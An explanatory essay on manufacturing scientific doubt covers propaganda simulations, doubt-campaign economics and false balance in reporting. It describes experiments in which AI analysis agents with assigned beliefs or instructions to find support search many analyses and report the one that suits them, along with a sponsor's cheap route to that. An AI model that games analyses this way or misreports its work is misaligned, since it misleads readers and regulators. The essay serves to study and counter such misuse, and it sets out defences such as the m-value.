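The simulation has scientists, policy makers and one propagandist. The scientists are comparing two actions, such as two medical treatments. Treatment A works half the time. Treatment B is new and slightly better, but the scientists do not know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse than A. In each round, the scientists who favour B try it a fixed number of times and tell their colleagues the results. All the scientists then revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability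 on new evidence. The policy makers do no research. They start out sceptical of B, hear from some of the scientists and revise their beliefs in the same way. In the tobacco case, "B is better" would stand for "cigarettes cause cancer", and the propagandist wants policy makers to keep believing the opposite.

In each round of selective sharing, the propagandist passes on only the scientists' results that happen to favour A. Every result is genuine, and the scientists publish everything. Even so, under many settings the scientists came to agree on the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite.

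Chance supplies the propagandist's material. Suppose that B really works 55% of the time. A study points the wrong way if B succeeds in fewer than half of its trials. For a study with an even number of trials, n, the probability that the number of successes, x, is that low is

P(x < n/2) = Σ [n! / (i!(n − i)!)] × 0.55ⁱ × 0.45ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to i = n/2 − 1.

Suppose the scientists in a field can run 1,000 trials in total. The number of contrary studies depends heavily on how they divide those trials into studies.

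| Trials per study | Number of studies | Chance that a study points the wrong way | Expected number of contrary studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 26% | 26 |
| 100 | 10 | 13% | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 1 | Under 0.1% | Almost none |

If 1,000 trials were split into 100 studies of ten trials each, a propagandist could fill a brochure with 26 honest studies whose results count against B, even though all the trials together would almost certainly favour B.

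How much damage these studies do depends on who else the policy makers hear from. In the simulation, the evidence for B is the surplus of successes over failures. An average ten-trial study has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, a surplus of one. The contrary studies average about three more failures than successes. If 20 scientists are all testing B, each round produces about five contrary studies, which together have about 16 surplus failures. A policy maker therefore has to hear directly from at least 16 of the 20 scientists for the evidence to favor B on average.

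That figure assumes that policy makers count a study twice if they receive it from both its author and the propagandist, as they do in the main version of the simulation. If they count it once, nine scientists are enough. And if each study has 100 trials instead of ten, two scientists are enough even with the double counting. (These numbers follow from the assumptions of Weatherall and colleagues, who report simulated averages instead.)

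More research does not always help. If the field grows to 40 scientists and policy makers still listen to only 16, the propagandist has twice as many contrary studies to pass on, while policy makers hear no more from the scientists themselves. A long scientific debate can also do harm, because each round gives the propagandist new material.

In biased production, the propagandist runs studies of B, using the same honest methods as the scientists, but publishes only those that come out against it. More money pays for more studies and leaves policy makers further from the truth. The propagandist always does best by making the studies as small as possible. In the extreme case, the propagandist runs 1,000 studies of one trial each and publishes only the 450 or so failures, so B never seems to work.

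Weatherall and colleagues conclude that selective sharing is often the better strategy, especially when the field is large, the question is difficult and the studies are small. It costs less, and nobody can dismiss the studies as industry-funded. This weakens the cost view, because other people have already paid for the research and the propagandist pays only to find and distribute favourable results. In 1954 the tobacco industry's research committee sent a pamphlet that emphasised favourable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers.

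A language model makes it cheaper to find convenient studies, because it can read thousands of abstracts and pick them out. But it can also help a policy maker consult all 20 scientists instead of a few, which is the best protection in the simulation. AI's effect on biased production is less clear. An agent can reanalyze existing data very cheaply, but that is not the same as running another small study, because analyses of one dataset share its errors. A reader who knew they came from the same data would not count them separately.

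Selective sharing also works badly when an effect is large. If B works 70% of the time, fewer than 5% of ten-trial studies point the wrong way. Smoking has a large effect on lung cancer, and the case-control and cohort studies that the Surgeon General's committee reviewed in 1964 all linked the two, so tobacco companies had almost no contrary studies of that sort to share. But they could promote sound research on other causes of lung cancer. Weatherall and colleagues mention Wilhelm Hueper, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer and whose work the tobacco industry supported.

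In what the philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner call industrial selection, a company funds scientists whose methods already tend to give results it likes. In their example, drug makers funded studies that measured irregular heartbeats and found that a class of heart drugs reduced them. Later studies counted deaths and found that the drugs substantially increased them. A company using this strategy still has to pay for laboratories and staff, so cheaper writing saves it little.

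Weatherall and colleagues do not claim that their simulation proves what happened with tobacco. The simulated policy makers are also rather naive, since they do not account for the propagandist sending them only one kind of result.

### Why a company might give up suddenly

The propagandist in the simulation never asks whether the campaign is worth the money. Bramoullé and Orset (2015), in *Manufacturing Doubt*, put that question at the centre. In their model, a government limits pollution according to how harmful citizens believe it to be. The industry can pay for reports that the pollution is harmless, and citizens mistake these for independent science. If scientists think that the pollution is harmful with probability p, and the industry has paid for m reports, citizens' belief in harm is

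q = p / (p + (1 − p)gᵐ).

Here g is P/(1 − P), where P is the probability that a single experiment gives the right answer. If P is 0.75, g is 3, and each report triples citizens' odds that the pollution is harmless.

Suppose the industry wants to lower citizens' belief in harm to 0.5, or even odds. That takes 2.7 reports if the scientists' belief is 0.95, 4.2 if it is 0.99 and 6.3 if it is 0.999. The industry would have to round these up to whole reports. Between 0.95 and 0.999, the scientists' odds on harm rise from 19 to 1 to 999 to 1, yet the industry needs only 3.6 more reports before rounding. A firmer consensus therefore gives citizens little protection as long as they take the reports at face value.

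Cost does limit a doubt campaign to some extent, because the total cost of the reports keeps growing, while the industry can gain at most the difference in profit between strict and lenient regulation. Once the reports cost more than that, the industry stops.

The industry's spending rises right up to this threshold and then drops to zero, rather than declining gradually, because half a campaign is nearly worthless. When scientists' belief is 0.99, the first report lowers citizens' belief only to 0.97. The second lowers it to 0.92, the third to 0.79, the fourth to 0.55 and the fifth to 0.29. A company that could afford only two reports would probably do better to buy none.

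In a numerical example from Bramoullé and Orset, the industry starts its campaign when scientists' belief in harm reaches 0.3. It keeps citizens' belief at 0.3 until scientists' belief reaches 0.97, when it gives up and citizens' belief jumps to 0.97. Bramoullé and Orset think this could help explain why regulation often comes long after a consensus, and why industries sometimes suddenly reverse their public position. A legal settlement closed the tobacco industry's research council, so its end is not a good example of such a reversal.

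When each report costs less, the industry starts campaigning at a lower level of worry among scientists, pushes citizens' belief lower and continues until scientists are more certain. Above a certain cost the industry never starts, so a fall in cost can lead to a campaign where there was none.

A simplified calculation shows how far the threshold might move. Suppose that lowering citizens' belief in harm to 0.5 is worth the cost of five reports to the industry, and that each report triples citizens' odds against harm. The industry then keeps going until the scientists' odds on harm reach 243 to 1, a belief of about 0.996. If the cost of a report halves, the industry can afford ten reports and gives up only at about 59,000 to 1, the square of the earlier odds.

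The cost here is the price of a report that citizens take to be independent, so this result supports the cost view less strongly than it first appears. The summary of the paper's 2018 version, also called *Manufacturing doubt*, states the assumption that citizens are unaware of what the industry is doing. A language model lowers the price of the text, but it does not supply a laboratory, a respected name or a journal's approval.

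The same formula shows the effect of trust. If readers discount the industry's reports, P stands for how reliable they believe a report to be. The table gives the number of reports that would then bring citizens' belief down to 0.5.

| Scientists' belief in harm | Readers think a report is right 75% of the time | 55% of the time | 51% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.7 | 15 | 74 |
| 0.99 | 4.2 | 23 | 115 |
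| 0.999 | 6.3 | 34 | 173 |

If readers think a report is no more reliable than a coin toss, no number of reports will persuade them. As long as they trust reports more than that, the industry can make up for lost trust by publishing more. If the reliability readers assign to each report falls from 75% to 51%, the industry needs about 27 times as many reports, but it would still save money if each one cost a hundredth as much as before.

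That assumes readers count every report separately, which they should not do if all of them repeat one company's case. It is less certain whether they do so in practice. Simon and Altay note that in psychological experiments people are more likely to believe a claim they have heard before, but the effect disappears when they distrust the source. Either way, the campaign needs a source that readers trust.

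A company can also attack trust in its critics. Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon consider an environmental group that knows how serious a problem is and must spend money to lobby. A moderate group lobbies only when the problem is serious, so the policy maker learns something from its lobbying. An extreme group lobbies either way, so the policy maker learns nothing from it. The company therefore only has to make the policy maker suspect that the group is extreme, and needs no evidence about the problem itself.

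Their main example is the climate scientist Ben Santer, a lead author of the second assessment report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz, writing in the Wall Street Journal, accused Santer of changing the report to deceive policy makers and the public. In fact Santer had edited a chapter in response to comments from other scientists. Forty colleagues signed Santer's reply, but the newspaper removed their names, so Santer seemed to be alone. The attack took one article, and it carried weight because of Seitz's reputation as a scientist and its publication in the Wall Street Journal, neither of which a language model could have provided.

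Bramoullé and Orset also argue that an independent agency funding research may want to pay for far more of it than would otherwise make sense, so that scientists become certain enough for the industry to give up. They call this "scientific overkill". If AI makes credible reports cheaper, the industry holds out for longer and this defence becomes more expensive.

### Why a neutral reporter repeats false claims

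Most people hear about research from reporters, who decide what to pass on. In another version of their simulation, Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who supplies all the policy makers' information. In each round, the journalist tries to be fair by sharing one result that favours B and one that favours A. The researchers compared this with sharing two results at random and with sharing everything.

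The "fair" journalist never did better than the others and often did much worse. Policy makers still moved towards the truth, because the results in favour of B are slightly stronger on average, but they moved slowly. In the earlier case of 20 scientists and ten-trial studies, two results chosen at random give B an average surplus of two successes, while the "fair" pair gives it only about half a success, so policy makers learn at about a quarter of the speed.

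From 1949 to 1987, a federal policy called the Fairness Doctrine similarly required US broadcasters to give a balanced account of controversial public issues. According to Oreskes and Conway, the tobacco industry used it to get airtime. But newspapers, which the policy did not cover, were also slow to give up balance. The New York Times routinely quoted the Tobacco Institute on whether smoking causes cancer until 1979 (Shapiro 2016, *Special Interests and the Media*), though its editors can hardly have thought the science was still in doubt.

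Shapiro's explanation is that reporters want to look neutral. Readers cannot judge the science or tell a lobby's invented claim from a fact, but they know that some reporters are partisans who will push one side whatever the evidence. In Shapiro's model, partisans never write two-sided reports, so a reporter who wants readers to trust and pay for future work quotes both sides whenever there is something to quote. Interest groups supply that material, and journalists' wish to tell both sides then "does the rest of the work", as Shapiro told the online magazine ProMarket.

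An interest group pays for a false claim only if it expects to gain more than the claim costs. Let v be how much more the best possible policy is worth to the group than the worst, and let k be the cost of a claim. After a two-sided report, readers know no more than before and settle on a policy halfway between the extremes. This policy is worth half of v more than the worst one to the group that the evidence contradicts. Suppose nearly all reporters care about looking neutral and very few are partisans. If k is less than half of v, the group makes its claim and readers learn nothing. If k is more than half of v, nobody makes false claims and readers learn everything the reporter knows.

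Big companies were probably always far below this cut-off. The 1998 oil industry draft proposed $600,000 for its media programme, a tiny sum next to what a treaty on greenhouse gases might have cost oil companies. Cutting that budget to a hundredth would still have left them below the cut-off. But a small trade group with $200,000 at stake would pay up to $100,000 for a claim that reporters will quote, so a fall in price from $150,000 to $20,000 would bring it into the debate. If Shapiro is right, cheaper claims matter little for oil and tobacco companies but a good deal for smaller interests. The price still has to include an expert whom a reporter is willing to quote.

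Shapiro also finds that clearer science can make the problem worse. When all the evidence points one way, the side it contradicts has more reason to cast doubt on it. Under some conditions, the extra false claims cancel out everything readers would have gained from better evidence.

The cost of producing a claim also determines whether a fairness rule is a good idea. A rule that makes reporters include every available claim protects readers from partisan reporters when claims are expensive, but forces honest reporters to pass on false claims when they are cheap. By making claims cheaper, AI could therefore turn a useful rule into a harmful one. In 2010, after criticism of its coverage of climate change and other scientific topics, the BBC revised its impartiality guidelines to say that minority views need not get the same weight as the prevailing consensus.

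More precise writing does not always solve this problem for reporters, because it can look biased. Shapiro's example is a 1998 Los Angeles Times article on record temperatures, which had a line under the headline about people who "remain skeptical". Most of the organised sceptics in the article were retired academics. A line saying that some retired scientists disputed global warming would have been accurate and more informative, but a newspaper with an environmental agenda would have written the same thing, so a reporter anxious to look neutral has a reason to leave it out. A weight-of-evidence answer has the same difficulty, because a reader who does not know the evidence may mistake an accurate account of its weight for bias.

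Shapiro admits that the basic model goes too far, because under a wide range of conditions its readers never learn anything, whereas people did eventually accept that smoking causes cancer. Journalists may also quote both sides because controversy is entertaining or because they are unsure themselves. Still, the theory fits much of the coverage. Shapiro cites a study of US television news which found that 69% of broadcasts on human-caused climate change between 1995 and 2004 gave roughly equal attention to the competing views.

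Shapiro wrote about journalists, so applying the theory to AI developers is an inference. A developer sells one chatbot to people of every political view and loses customers if many of them decide it is partisan. The developer therefore has a similar reason to train its model to give both sides of anything that sounds controversial. An interest group would then only have to keep a settled question sounding controversial, without convincing anyone.

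In Shapiro's model, reporters can reduce readers' suspicion by disclosing their politics. If readers know that a reporter votes Republican, they will not suspect the reporter of working for Greenpeace when a story says that climate change is real. This remedy would probably not suit an AI developer, because a company that wants customers from both parties can't easily declare support for one of them.

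Another remedy relies on the desire to look honest, and it may suit developers better. Reporters who care only about looking honest, and not about looking neutral, report the evidence as it is. Outsiders can ask a chatbot the same settled question thousands of times and publish the results, which is much harder to do with a reporter. If customers paid attention to such tests, false balance could damage a developer's reputation as much as partisanship does.

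## What happens when AI agents do the data analysis

The tobacco companies paid for new studies or promoted other people's. A sponsor can spend less by having an AI agent reanalyse existing data until one of the results suits it. This can work because most datasets allow more than one reasonable analysis.

### Why one dataset can give many answers

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether immigration weakens public support for the welfare state. For decades, international surveys have included questions about whether the government should provide benefits such as jobs, health care and housing. The researcher has to decide which of these questions to use, which countries and years to include, what else to adjust for and which statistical model to fit. Even seven such choices with three reasonable options each would give 3⁷ = 2,187 possible analyses.

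A seemingly minor choice about how to measure something can decide the result of an analysis. Immigration, for example, can be measured as the share of residents born abroad or as the number of people arriving, and either measure is easy to defend. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) found that, with the other choices held constant, using the foreign-born share cut the odds of finding that immigration raises support to about a ninth, while using arrivals raised them about fivefold.

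Human researchers can reach different conclusions from the same data without anyone cheating. When 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, 20 found significant evidence of bias and nine did not, as Bertran, Fogliato and Wu recount in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026). Language models' results also vary, even with identical instructions. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) made 480 attempts at one analysis of Canadian government appointments, using six models without assigned personas. Most attempts found no significant relationship, but the estimates differed in size and even in sign. Much of the variation came from routine data handling, such as how the code sorted records and treated missing values.

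### Agents with opposing beliefs

Miao and colleagues tested whether a belief alone would lead agents to different answers. They chose four questions that researchers have disagreed on: whether immigration affects support for welfare, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For each question they wrote two opposing personas, each a short paragraph stating a belief, and gave each persona to 20 agents.

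All 160 agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and were instructed to analyse the data rigorously. None of the personas included a request for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and could see its earlier results. It then picked one of the 100 models to report.

The agents with a pro-immigration persona tended to report that immigration raises support for welfare, and those with an anti-immigration persona tended to report the opposite. The average gap between them was 2.0 percentage points of support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population. Among 42 human teams that had analysed the same surveys, the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams was 2.8 points, so the agents reproduced 72% of it. The opposing personas also produced a gap on the other three questions. A gap of 0.8 points on the immigration question remained after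 Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link between immigration and support for welfare.

The 72% figure depends on a disputed human result. Borjas and Breznau (2026) studied 158 researchers in 71 teams and concluded in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* that the researchers' views on immigration had influenced their estimates. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reply in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* that a coding error effectively excluded four teams whose results went against the theory, and that the effect is no longer significant when those teams are included. They tried 84 versions of the analysis, and according to Stats and Society's *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, only the original and two close variants gave a significant effect.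 Borjas and Breznau call the claim of a coding error false in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026). If Auspurg and Brüderl are right, the human gap is a poor basis for comparison, but the gap between the agents remains, because Miao and colleagues assigned the beliefs themselves and held everything else fixed.

The agents' logs show how the gap arose. In the first round, the opposing personas gave nearly identical results. The gap then widened from round to round as the agents tried different analyses. For example, pro-immigration agents made more use of arrivals, the measure that favours a positive answer. When two agents with opposing personas saw almost the same negative estimate in a simple model, the anti-immigration agent took it as evidence that immigration reduces support, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to other differences between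 countries and planned further adjustments.

Each agent then chose one result to report, which widened the gap further. On all four questions, the chosen result fitted the agent's persona better than the average result from its last round. A reader of the final report would see only the chosen result.

Review did little to expose any of this. Another agent first checked the reports and fixed some errors, and an AI reviewer running on a different company's model then passed 137 of the 160 (86%). Three people with PhD-level training in statistics judged each of 40 analyses without knowing that an AI had produced them, and a majority passed 31 (78%). Both the AI and human reviewers worked from a summary of the method about as detailed as a journal article would give, and looked only for errors serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. The human reviewers often disagreed with one another,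 so a pass is a fairly weak endorsement. The AI reviewer passed analyses from opposing personas at similar rates, so its verdicts could not have helped a reader decide which side to believe.

Human reviewers may detect human bias more easily than AI bias. In *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, the working paper on the human teams, Borjas and Breznau report that peers gave lower marks to the methods of teams with strong views in either direction.

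### Agents with instructions to find support

Bertran and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 4,946 runs, four models and three datasets. The datasets were the football data, data from a trial of whether AI tools slow programmers down, and surveys on television news and political views. All agents given the same dataset had to estimate the same quantity, which removed one source of disagreement. The five personas were a sceptic who expected the hypothesis to be false, a neutral analyst, a believer, and two that actively looked for supporting evidence, one much more aggressively than the other.

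AI agents given the most aggressive persona declared the hypothesis supported in a larger share of runs than those given the sceptic persona, by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the programming trial. The sceptic and the believer differed only modestly, so in this experiment an instruction to search for support mattered much more than a belief.

An AI auditor read the complete record of each run, including the code and intermediate results. It rejected 21% to 23% of the runs by the sceptic, the neutral analyst and the believer, but 53% and 57% of those by the two personas that sought confirmation. Dropping the rejected runs narrowed the differences in support but did not remove them. Unlike the auditor, the reviewers in the other experiment saw only the chosen analysis, so they could not know what the agent had tried and discarded. Readers of a company's paper usually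 see only the chosen analysis too.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, returned to the immigration surveys with two newer agents, Claude Code and Codex, running each 20 times under each set of instructions. Instructions that stated an anti-immigration belief changed which methods the agents used but had no detectable effect on their average estimates. An instruction to choose results that fitted the hypothesis had little effect on Codex, but it raised the number of Claude Code runs that declared the hypothesis supported from two to 18, even though their estimates hardly changed. Fewer Claude Code runs under this instruction had set a rule in advance for what would count as support.

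| Experiment | Effect of a stated belief | Effect of an instruction to find support |
|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | A gap 72% as large as the one among human teams | Not tested |
| Bertran and colleagues | Modest | 34 to 66 points more support than under the sceptic |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | No detectable shift in estimates; support in 5 of 20 runs instead of 2 (Claude Code), 4 instead of 3 (Codex) | Support in 18 of 20 runs instead of 2 (Claude Code), 5 instead of 3 (Codex) |

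Differences between the experiments may explain their conflicting findings about beliefs. Miao and colleagues made each agent choose one headline result from 100 and reminded it of its perspective in every round. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in a run, which would hide the effect of choosing one. The experiments also used different models.

The disagreement may not matter much to a doubt campaign, because a sponsor can run an agent many times and report only the results it wants. Two of Claude Code's 20 neutral runs supported the immigration hypothesis. If one neutral run in ten reaches the conclusion a sponsor wants, and the runs are independent, 20 runs have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of producing it at least once. This works even if no agent is biased. It resembles biased production but is cheaper, because the sponsor reanalyzes old data instead of funding new studies.

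The problem persists in newer models. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for one compelling finding. The agents reported a statistically significant result 54% to 98% of the time, compared with about 5% for a single test chosen in advance. Some agents tried to correct for having run many tests, but the correction failed because they had chosen which tests to count after seeing the data.

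### What $1.68 buys

Each analysis in the experiment by Miao and colleagues took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, or less than two cents per fitted model. Because 14% of the reports failed review, each usable report cost about $2. At $1.68 each, the 20 neutral runs in the calculation above would cost about $34.

The Tobacco Institute paid Gio Gori $30,077 for one paper, enough to buy almost 18,000 of these analyses. The tobacco research council spent about $47,000 per publication, which would buy about 28,000. Adjusting for inflation would make both numbers of analyses higher.

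Older doubt campaigns paid for more than analysis, and an agent's report still lacks a credible author and a publisher. The $1.68 also excludes the cost of the data, since governments and universities spent decades collecting the surveys that Miao and colleagues used. Analysis was probably never the largest expense in a doubt campaign, so making it almost free lowers the total cost by much less than the comparison suggests.

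The data for the coffee question came from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a large US government survey that combines interviews, medical examinations and laboratory tests. Anyone can download it, and journals have accepted many simple papers based on it. In 2025, Tulsi Suchak and colleagues reported in PLOS Biology that they had found 341 formulaic papers, each linking a single factor in the survey to a single health condition. About four such papers appeared each year from 2014 to 2021, compared with 190 in 2024 by early October. Many used only some of the available years or participants without a clear reason, and they generally did not correct for the false positives that come from testing many pairs of factors and conditions.

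Suchak and colleagues suspected that AI tools and paper mills (businesses that sell authorship of manufactured papers) caused the surge. The timing is consistent with this, but it does not show how any particular paper was produced. There is also no reason to think that most of these papers served a company's interests, since academics have their own reasons to want long publication lists. But peer review did not stop the papers, so a campaign that only needs something to cite may find it easy to publish, at least in less selective journals. It can also selectively share weak papers by academics who have no connection to it.

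### Would this work on a settled question?

Neither of the two large experiments used a settled question, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer. Miao and colleagues chose disputed questions, and on immigration the true effect seems to be small, if there is one. In the median estimate from thousands of acceptable analyses of the immigration surveys, support fell by less than 0.2 percentage points for each extra point of immigration. The middle 95% of the estimates spanned 4 points, about 2.8 times as wide as the average margin of error of a single analysis. Because the estimates vary so much around such a small effect, an analyst can find that immigration raises support or that it lowers it.

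Smoking is different, because there may well be no defensible way to analyze the data from the early cohort studies and conclude that smoking is harmless. In those studies, smokers died of lung cancer at almost eleven times the rate of nonsmokers. For some other cause to explain that difference, it would have to be at least that many times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. Adjusting for income or dropping a few years of data would not come close to removing it.

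Published findings vary considerably in how well they hold up under alternative analyses. Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues reanalysed 17 economics papers using methods that expert reviewers considered at least as valid as the originals. The share of these tests that remained statistically significant ranged from 0% to 93% across the papers, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The robustness reproducibility of the American Economic Review* (2025). An agent looking for a null result would find one much more easily in the paper at 0% than in the paper at 93%.

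*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) comes closest to testing agents on settled science, although it used invented data. Yang created records for 20,000 patients in which an exposure caused throat cancer, with an odds ratio of about 1.8 to 1.9 (the odds of cancer were nearly twice as high among the exposed). Some agents read that the exposure was alcohol, which does cause this cancer, while others read that it was COVID-19 vaccination. The numbers were identical, and Yang did not give the agents a persona or ask for a particular answer.

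Three of the four agents consistently found harm from alcohol but usually not from vaccination. The fourth, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave the same verdict for both. The difference often depended on whether the agent adjusted for doctor's visits and medication recorded after the exposure. If an exposure makes people ill, they see doctors more often, so comparing only people with similar numbers of visits hides part of the harm. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred an analysis with this mistake in 6% of the alcohol runs and 66% of the vaccination runs. In Yang's second dataset, the exposure caused no harm, but the same mistake made it appear harmful. Two agents preferred the mistaken analysis in some alcohol runs but no vaccination runs.

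Agents therefore seem to lean towards what they already believe, which gives well-known findings some protection. Without instructions, most of these agents would be poor tools for casting doubt on the link between alcohol and cancer. But the same tendency could help a company whose product has an undeserved reputation for being harmless, because an agent might explain away the first good evidence against it. Clearer instructions helped. When Yang specified what to estimate and which measurements came after the exposure, the share of runs by one agent, GLM-5.2, that found the harm rose from 12% to 46% with the vaccination label and stayed at 100% with the alcohol label.

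The effect in Yang's data is about the same size as the ratio for smoking and bladder cancer in 1964, when that link was still an open question. Flexible analysis is probably most useful to a campaign at this stage, when a harm is real but moderate and experts have not yet agreed on it. Agents were not asked to make a known harm disappear in Yang's study or in the two large experiments, so how far a determined sponsor could get with real data on a settled question remains untested.

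### Checking a result against the analyses nobody reported

Miao and colleagues also propose a defence, which uses the low price of analysis to check published results. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the reported one by chance if there were no real effect. It takes the analysis path as given, so it cannot show that someone chose the path for its result. Their "m-value" measures how unusual a result is among all the acceptable analyses of the same data:

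m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result as low or lower) and (share with a result as high or higher).

Suppose there are 200 acceptable analyses of whether a pesticide raises the risk of a disease. Most find that it does, but the manufacturer publishes one that does not. If only three of the 200, including the published one, estimate a risk that low, the published result has an m-value of 2 × 3/200 = 0.03. A result with 90 analyses at or below it would have an m-value of 0.9. If researchers picked acceptable analyses at random, only 5% of their results would have an m-value below 0.05.

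To get the comparison set, Miao and colleagues have agents with opposing and neutral personas analyse the data many times, log everything they try and discard analyses that fail review. They call this the Agentic Bootstrap. For the immigration question, it produced 4,392 analyses for about $100. Of 897 results from the human teams, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, almost three times as many as random choice would give. One result was a negative effect more than 12 standard errors from zero, but its m-value was only 0.03.

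A low m-value does not prove bad faith, because an analyst may get an unusual answer by using a better method than everyone else. A result with a high m-value can still be false, since a flaw in the data can push every analysis the same way. The value also depends on which analyses the agents try. Rebuilding the set of analyses with another company's model changed few of the verdicts on the human results, but different models may miss the same analyses.

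Gunsilius and colleagues check the agent itself by rerunning it on many random portions of the data and counting how often it chooses the same analysis. Suppose the agent chooses that analysis at twice its overall rate when the result looks as good as the reported one. By Bayes' rule, the reported p-value should then be doubled, so 0.03 becomes 0.06, which is no longer significant. In simulations, this correction lowered the rate of false findings to about 5%.

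Both checks require the data, and the second also requires the same agent and instructions. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish their prompts along with their code. Honest researchers may agree, but a company that has run 500 analyses and published one has a strong reason to refuse. Much industry data is also private. Journals and regulators could require disclosure before they consider a study.

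A company could also use AI agents to cheaply run thousands of defensible analyses of the public data behind someone else's inconvenient study, then publicise only those that find no harm. The right response would be to ask what share of all the analyses find no harm. For smoking and lung cancer, probably almost none would, but for a real risk of moderate size there might be enough to fill a submission to a regulator.

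## Documented uses of AI to contest scientific findings and regulation

In the experiments on data analysis, researchers acted as the sponsor. Outside the laboratory, three cases are documented well enough to examine: a tool for reviewing health studies, partly funded by the chemical industry; a climate paper with a chatbot as its lead author; and an email campaign against air-quality rules in Southern California. Only the first has a known industry sponsor, and it isn't certain that anyone used AI in the California case.

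### Tony Cox's reviewing tool

Tony Cox, a risk analyst in Colorado, has argued for years that research on air pollution mistakes correlation for causation. During the first Trump administration he chaired the committee of outside scientists that advises the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on air quality standards. In 2022 and 2023 the American Chemistry Council, the trade association of US chemical makers, gave his firm seed money for an AI tool that checks epidemiological papers for causal claims that the data do not support. The amount is unclear.

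*An AI assistant to help review and improve causal reasoning* (Cox, 2023) describes a tool that uses a fixed script to feed ChatGPT one section of a paper at a time. The model fills in tables of claims, weaknesses and recommended caveats, which the script saves and includes in later steps. The script starts with the study design and ends with the abstract, so a weakness found in the design affects the verdict on the paper's main claim. The model then condenses the results into a short report, like one a journal editor might send to authors.

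Cox tried the tool on a study of 68.5 million Americans on Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. The study found that cutting fine particles by 10 micrograms per cubic metre lowered the risk of death by 6 to 7%, and estimated that a stricter US standard would save about 143,000 lives in a decade. In an ordinary chat, ChatGPT described this as strong evidence of causation. After working through the script, it called the causal claim overly optimistic and suggested a "more measured policy recommendation".

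Cox takes the change as a sign that the script draws out deeper criticism. He is partly right, because some of the later comments are much more specific. But the script also specifies what to look for. It includes a warning that the discussion section may contain unsupported claims and an instruction to assess the abstract sceptically. The experiments with personas showed that instructions like these can change a model's conclusions, so it is hard to know how much of the new verdict came from closer reading. Cox did no formal evaluation. He thought one criticism was wrong because the model had misidentified a check on the results as a search through many tests for a favourable one. All the points he thought it had missed would have made the review harsher.

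Cox has a good argument for building such a tool, because researchers often claim more than their data can show. Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026) quotes a study that used language models to check 194,631 cross-sectional social science articles. Cross-sectional designs reveal associations but generally cannot show what causes what. On average, 46% of the articles used causal language in the title or abstract, and the yearly share had risen from 20% to 60% since 2000. In an experiment with 1,105 people, readers often took such abstracts as evidence of causation. The problem may be more or less common in epidemiology. No human reviewer could check that many papers, but software can check them all against the same questions.

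Cox also points out that a written script exposes the reviewer's assumptions. People can argue about the questions before anyone knows which paper they will be applied to, which is rarely possible with a human reviewer. He discloses that he based the questions on his own critique of a 2022 EPA risk assessment.

Cox's critics think his tool automates an old industry tactic. Environmental Health News' *New AI tool raises concerns over industry's ability to sow doubt* summarises a Guardian report on emails that show Cox working closely with industry groups, including Exxon and Chevron. It quotes Chris Frey, an associate dean of engineering at North Carolina State University, who said that science denial often contains valid points but misleads through "either overemphasis or omission". A list of true weaknesses can mislead in this way. For example, someone could have accurately listed flaws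 in every smoking study that the Surgeon General's committee reviewed in 1964.

The deeper disagreement is about what should count as proof. In 2019 Cox's committee drafted advice that the EPA should consider only studies directly showing that a change in pollution or regulation changes people's health. Gretchen Goldman and the Harvard biostatistician Francesca Dominici, who also worked on the Medicare study, objected in the journal *Science*. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Science Paper Refutes EPA Science Advice on Assessing Particulate Pollution Dangers*, they wrote that this standard would create a "nearly unattainable burden of proof", since nobody can ethically expose people to harmful pollution as an experiment.

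Several kinds of evidence indicate that fine particles are harmful, and a review of one paper can easily overlook some of them. A 2026 review, *Invisible exposure, visible harm*, accepts that most of the studies are observational and that income, noise or other pollutants could bias them in either direction. But animal experiments and studies of volunteers' blood vessels also indicate harm, and life expectancy or mortality improved in several places after pollution fell. Some of these natural experiments gave less clear results. A reanalysis of Ireland's coal bans found fewer deaths from respiratory disease but weaker evidence of fewer deaths from heart disease. The EPA and the American Heart Association have concluded from the combined evidence that fine particles cause cardiovascular harm, but how many deaths a stricter standard would prevent is less certain.

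Cox designed the first version of the tool to question claims that an exposure causes harm. The model first lists the paper's claims about which exposures cause which health effects, and if it finds none, the review may stop there. A paper reporting that a chemical had no detectable effect could therefore escape scrutiny, although it can also be flawed, for example because the study followed too few people or measured exposure badly.

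The second version compares several papers at once. *An AI assistant for critically assessing and synthesizing clusters of journal articles* (Cox, 2025) tests it on four papers about formaldehyde and leukaemia whose conclusions partly conflict. The tool therefore takes in evidence on both sides, but nobody has shown that it scrutinises both sides equally. One test would be to give it two copies of a paper that differ only in whether the result shows harm, and compare its objections. Cox has made this version free to use online, so his critics could run the test.

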